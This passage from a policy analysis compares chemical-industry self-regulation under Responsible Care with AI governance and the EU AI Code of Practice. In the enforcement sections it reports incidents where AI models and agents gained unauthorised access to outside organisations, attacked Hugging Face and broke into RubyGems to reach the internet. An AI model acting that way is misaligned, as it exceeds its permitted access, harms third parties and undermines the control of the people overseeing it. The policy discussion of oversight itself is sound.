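The association tried voluntary peer reviews in 1996 and announced compulsory outside certification in 2002. By then, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest, only 25 percent of Responsible Care went beyond what the law required, down from 87 percent in 1988, and outsiders were calling for independent oversight. Research may also have contributed to the change. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal government report that credited his work with Lenox with a direct role in improving the programme.

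Certification began in 2005. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, explain that accredited firms had to audit every member's headquarters and a sample of its plants by the end of 2007, and that companies then had to renew their certificates every three years. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and measuring progress towards them, but did not require it to keep emissions below any particular level.

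*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), the final version of that work, is the best study of what happened to pollution. It follows 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and tests whether members' emissions fell more after 2005 than those of other chemical plants. The study corrected for companies' reasons for joining and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions.

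The 2013 draft, which used a slightly different sample of 935 plants, shows how easily one could conclude otherwise. These are the simple falls in air releases from the years before 2005 to the years after:

| | Member plants | Other plants |
|---|---|---|
| Average releases, in pounds | 37% | 18% |
| Typical plant's releases (geometric mean) | 46% | 50% |

The second row, which gives every plant's percentage change equal weight, shows no advantage for members. Certification looks successful in the first row, but a few very large plants dominate that average. After adjusting for other differences between the plants, Vidovic and colleagues estimated that certification raised emissions by about 5 percent, well within the margin of error.

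Certification may still have had some effect. Members knew from 2002 that auditors were coming, so some may have improved before 2005, which would hide part of the effect. The draft also found signs that members did better in 2009 and 2010. Still, a large and immediate effect would probably have shown up. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents either.

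The programme is still running. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports nearly 1,200 member plants with outside audits and a 6 percent fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. It gives no figures for non-members, so it can't show whether the code or the audits caused the fall.

### When AI companies share a code

Joint pledges by AI companies, such as those made at Seoul and the White House, could hide poor safety practices in the same way. If customers and politicians notice only that a company has signed, the least careful signatory gets as much credit as the most careful one. The studies of the chemical industry give good reason to watch for this, but they don't show that it has happened in AI.

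Responsible Care had well over 100 members, many of them obscure, whereas frontier AI developers are few and famous. When King and Lenox surveyed business students, fewer than 4 percent recognised the average chemical company or its brands. By contrast, people can blame OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face without blaming Google. A small group can also watch its members more closely. But even a small group has the same problem if outsiders can't tell its members apart. With six companies sharing the 5 units of goodwill, a careful one would still get only 0.83 for its 3.

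The nuclear industry's experience suggests that even a small group needs limited competition among its members and a regulator behind it for self-regulation to work. King and Lenox cite research crediting the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, they competed less with one another, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice showed the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. Frontier developers are also few, but they compete fiercely, and no American regulator can yet close one down over a bad assessment.

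AI also has less complete public data than the chemical industry. The studies of Responsible Care were possible only because the law made members and non-members report the same chemicals every year. Companies filed those reports themselves, and members may have reported more carefully, but researchers could at least compare the two groups. By contrast, no law makes every AI developer report how often its filters fail, for example, and California will publish safety incidents only as anonymised totals. A weak AI code could therefore fail without anyone being able to measure the failure. Researchers would also lack a comparison group, as they do for SB 53, because nearly all companies in a concentrated industry tend to join a code at about the same time.

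Public data did not stop the free riding in the chemical industry, though. Anyone could look up a plant's chemical releases throughout the period, but most people presumably never did, as with the mines' safety records. An AI code would need to put each company's results where customers and investors will see them.

The AI disasters people fear most are rare and sudden, so they resemble industrial accidents more than routine pollution, and the evidence on accidents is the most encouraging part of this case. But a chemical explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas someone who uses a model to make a weapon may harm people with no connection to the model's developer. A shared code might therefore do more to stop models escaping from a company's own systems than to stop customers misusing them.

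King and Lenox suspect that such codes need penalties from "informed outsiders", because a trade association is badly placed to punish its own members. The results of certification suggest that the outsiders must also check how well a company's processes work. An AI auditor who confirms only that a company has a process for monitoring its models does much the same job as the chemical auditors did. It would be better for the auditor to measure how often the monitoring missed something and publish the figure under the company's name.

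## The EU Code of Practice: disclosure, outside evaluation and a common standard together

The American chemical industry ran Responsible Care itself, and no regulator could punish a member for ignoring it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but a company that signs it is choosing how to comply with a law it has to obey anyway.

That law is the AI Act, which came into force in 2024 and introduces its duties in stages. Since August 2025, every developer of a general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", have further duties. According to a summary by Nemko, a certification company, they must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and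 protect the models and their hardware from attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and Illinois. The group therefore probably includes the Claude models that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that follows the Code has less paperwork and more legal certainty than one that proves its compliance some other way. The Code includes a warning that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that does not sign must design its own method and defend it to the regulator.

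### What a signatory has to do

Most of the Code's rules on severe risks are in its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory to first write a safety framework and send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework must define risk tiers, outline the safeguards each tier requires, and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. At least once a year, the company must review whether it has followed the framework and record any lapses.

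Every signatory must assess four risks:

- A model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack.
- People lose the ability to direct, change or shut down a model.
- A model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Someone uses a model to manipulate large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The first three overlap with California's definition of catastrophic risk, but the fourth goes beyond it. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

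For each of the four risks, the company sets measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case, for example, its tests failed to bring out the model's full abilities. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not go on developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. This rule is close to the promise to pause that Anthropic, which has signed the Code, dropped from its own policy in February 2026. But each company decides what counts as acceptable, so outsiders would find it hard to show that a company should have stopped.

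Before releasing a model, the company sends the AI Office a model report, which must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that argument would fail. The report must also include all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. If a company reports that its model failed a hacking test, an official might see from the samples that the model nearly succeeded, or that a software fault stopped it. The company draws the samples itself, so this is a weaker check than the unannounced repeat measurements in Gujarat, though the office can ask for more samples.

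The office does not have to approve the report before the company releases the model. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version.

The Code repeatedly calls for "state of the art" methods, defined as going beyond accepted best practice. This could turn part of the race to the top into a legal duty. If one developer invents a much better test for loss of control, other signatories would find it hard to justify using the old one. This still depends on someone inventing the better test and on the AI Office noticing that the others have fallen behind.

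The Code does less to make test results comparable, because developers still choose their own tasks and thresholds. But they must describe their tests in similar detail, and must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it would.

### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

Signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk before releasing it. Each developer chooses its own evaluators, but they may not depend on it financially or be under its control, which should exclude any evaluator that gets most of its income from that developer. Evaluators get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

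A company can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one the company has already assessed. This is reasonable for, say, a smaller and cheaper version of an existing model. The second is when the company searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Since qualified evaluators are scarce, companies might use this second exception often. The AI Office could make it harder to use by keeping its own list of available evaluators.

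After release, companies must give outside evaluators free access to the model and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This gives evaluators a stronger right than METR had under Anthropic's veto.

All of this concerns evaluations of models. The Code does not clearly require an outsider to check whether a company followed its framework, so the AI Office is mainly responsible for checking. Illinois will require an outside check from 2028.

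### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a copy of the model's weights leaving secure storage | 5 days |
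| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The second row includes cases that California's law does not cover, since a break-in at another company can count even if nobody dies or is injured.

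### What officials see and the public does not

The AI Office must treat what companies send it as confidential. Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information.

| | From the full report to the AI Office | From a published summary |
|---|---|---|
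| Customers | Nothing, because they never see it | Can compare general descriptions of risks and safeguards |
| Rivals | Nothing | Can copy a safeguard, but may also learn how capable the model is |
| Officials | Can check claims against results, compare companies and demand changes | Can check whether the public version is misleading |

Confidential reports therefore don't help a careful developer win more business, but they avoid much of the danger Ding describes and give developers one less excuse for leaving out bad results.

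The Code's requirements can work if officials punish companies that lack safeguards. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3 percent is $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Even a small chance of such a fine could outweigh the cost of many safeguards.

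OpenAI's published summary, the Frontier Governance Framework, shows the drawback for the public, because none of its tiers triggers a particular safeguard. The Code requires the full framework to outline the safeguards for each tier, so it should be more detailed, but only the AI Office can check whether it is.

### Who signed, and who refused

By April 2026, the European Commission listed 28 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small and don't build frontier models, so the total overstates how many developers the safety chapter affects. Commission officials say in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that most relevant developers have signed.

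xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and has to show in other ways that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would badly harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. xAI is a surprising company to accept only the safety chapter, given its record with its own framework. Its objections suggest that copyright was a bigger obstacle than safety.

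Meta refused to sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek are also missing from the list of signatories. The Act still applies to any of these companies that offers a covered model in the EU.

Meta's complaint about uncertainty is partly justified. The Code often uses "appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, and this gives companies little guidance. The best defense of this vagueness is that precise rules for AI go out of date quickly, as California's computing threshold has. But the vagueness also gives officials considerable discretion, so how well the Code works depends heavily on their competence.

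The burden on companies is a weaker objection. Evaluations and reports take staff time, and when Google signed the code, it warned that the rules could slow European AI and expose trade secrets. But the leading developers already did some of this work, and small companies may send less detailed reports.

Other critics think the companies had too much influence over the Code. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that model developers had been invited to special workshops while other participants had far less access. But independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and Meta refused to sign the Code, which would be surprising if it had been written to suit the company. Still, the Code lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a large concession even if they didn't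 ask for it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model for its own evaluation, require safeguards, fine a developer, and restrict or recall a model. It prefers to start by talking with a company about improving its practices, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. A regulation with detailed procedures for evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

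A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has delayed the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that this delay does not directly affect the office's powers over general-purpose models. However, models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes.

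The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation. Some questions concern security, outside testing and how companies monitor models after release.

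OpenAI and Anthropic have received closer attention because of the attack on Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. This is some evidence that officials critically read what companies send them.

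By early December, no finding or fine against a developer under these rules had become public. The Commission opened a formal investigation into X over its Grok tool in January 2026, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

Staffing may limit how much the office can check. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Forty people can read reports from a few developers, but they probably can't repeat many of the developers' tests.

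### Does the Act reach models in testing?

The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such models. The Act is largely a product law whose duties often depend on placing something on the market, and it exempts some research. The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply before release.

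The Code is clearer than the AI Act about unreleased models, because signatories promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including during development. But if the Act does not cover unreleased models, the AI Office may have trouble punishing a company that breaks this promise.

The reporting rules have already caused confusion. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a blog post from a training company, says OpenAI filed a report but may not have had to.

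OpenAI filed no formal report on an earlier incident, in May 2026, when its agents got into RubyGems, a site that distributes software. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said the agents were only trying to get internet access for harmless tasks. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report, although the Act does not say clearly how severe an incident must be to require one.

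OpenAI may have decided that the damage was too small to count as serious. If companies can decide this alone, the AI Office will hear least about borderline cases, which could help it anticipate worse ones. The office could largely fix this by publishing examples of incidents that companies must report, including some from testing.

### What the Code has changed

The clearest changes are in company documents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published three months before enforcement began, apparently contains the company's first tiers for loss of control. California also requires companies to address loss of control, but only the Code requires measurable tiers for it, so the Code is the most likely reason OpenAI has them.

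Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code named that risk. The timing suggests the Code had some influence, though the company attributed the addition to its own research. The same version loosened the company's conditions for a release, so the new category did not make the framework stricter overall.

Some of the practices in the Code came before it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or done. The Code isn't the reason a company adopted a practice it already had, though it may make that practice harder to abandon.

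There is less evidence that the Code has affected outside testing. METR's pilot with four developers and the British tests of OpenAI's models took place under separate arrangements, and neither shows that the Code made a company accept a test it would otherwise have refused.

The AI Office's new powers may have had more influence on access to models. Stan reports that European officials spent months trying to get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and that Anthropic agreed in June 2026. OpenAI had already offered the Commission access to one of its models, according to the privacy association IAPP, and a Commission spokesperson had said the office would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August. Anthropic therefore had both OpenAI's example and the August legal deadline to consider, and nobody has shown which mattered more.

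Europe had limited access to Mythos before that because Anthropic had restricted the model everywhere over its hacking ability, not because of the Code. Meta's decision to withhold some of its Llama models from Europe can't be an effect of the Code either, because Meta made it in 2024, before the Code existed. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, but the main dispute at the time was about using Europeans' personal data for training.
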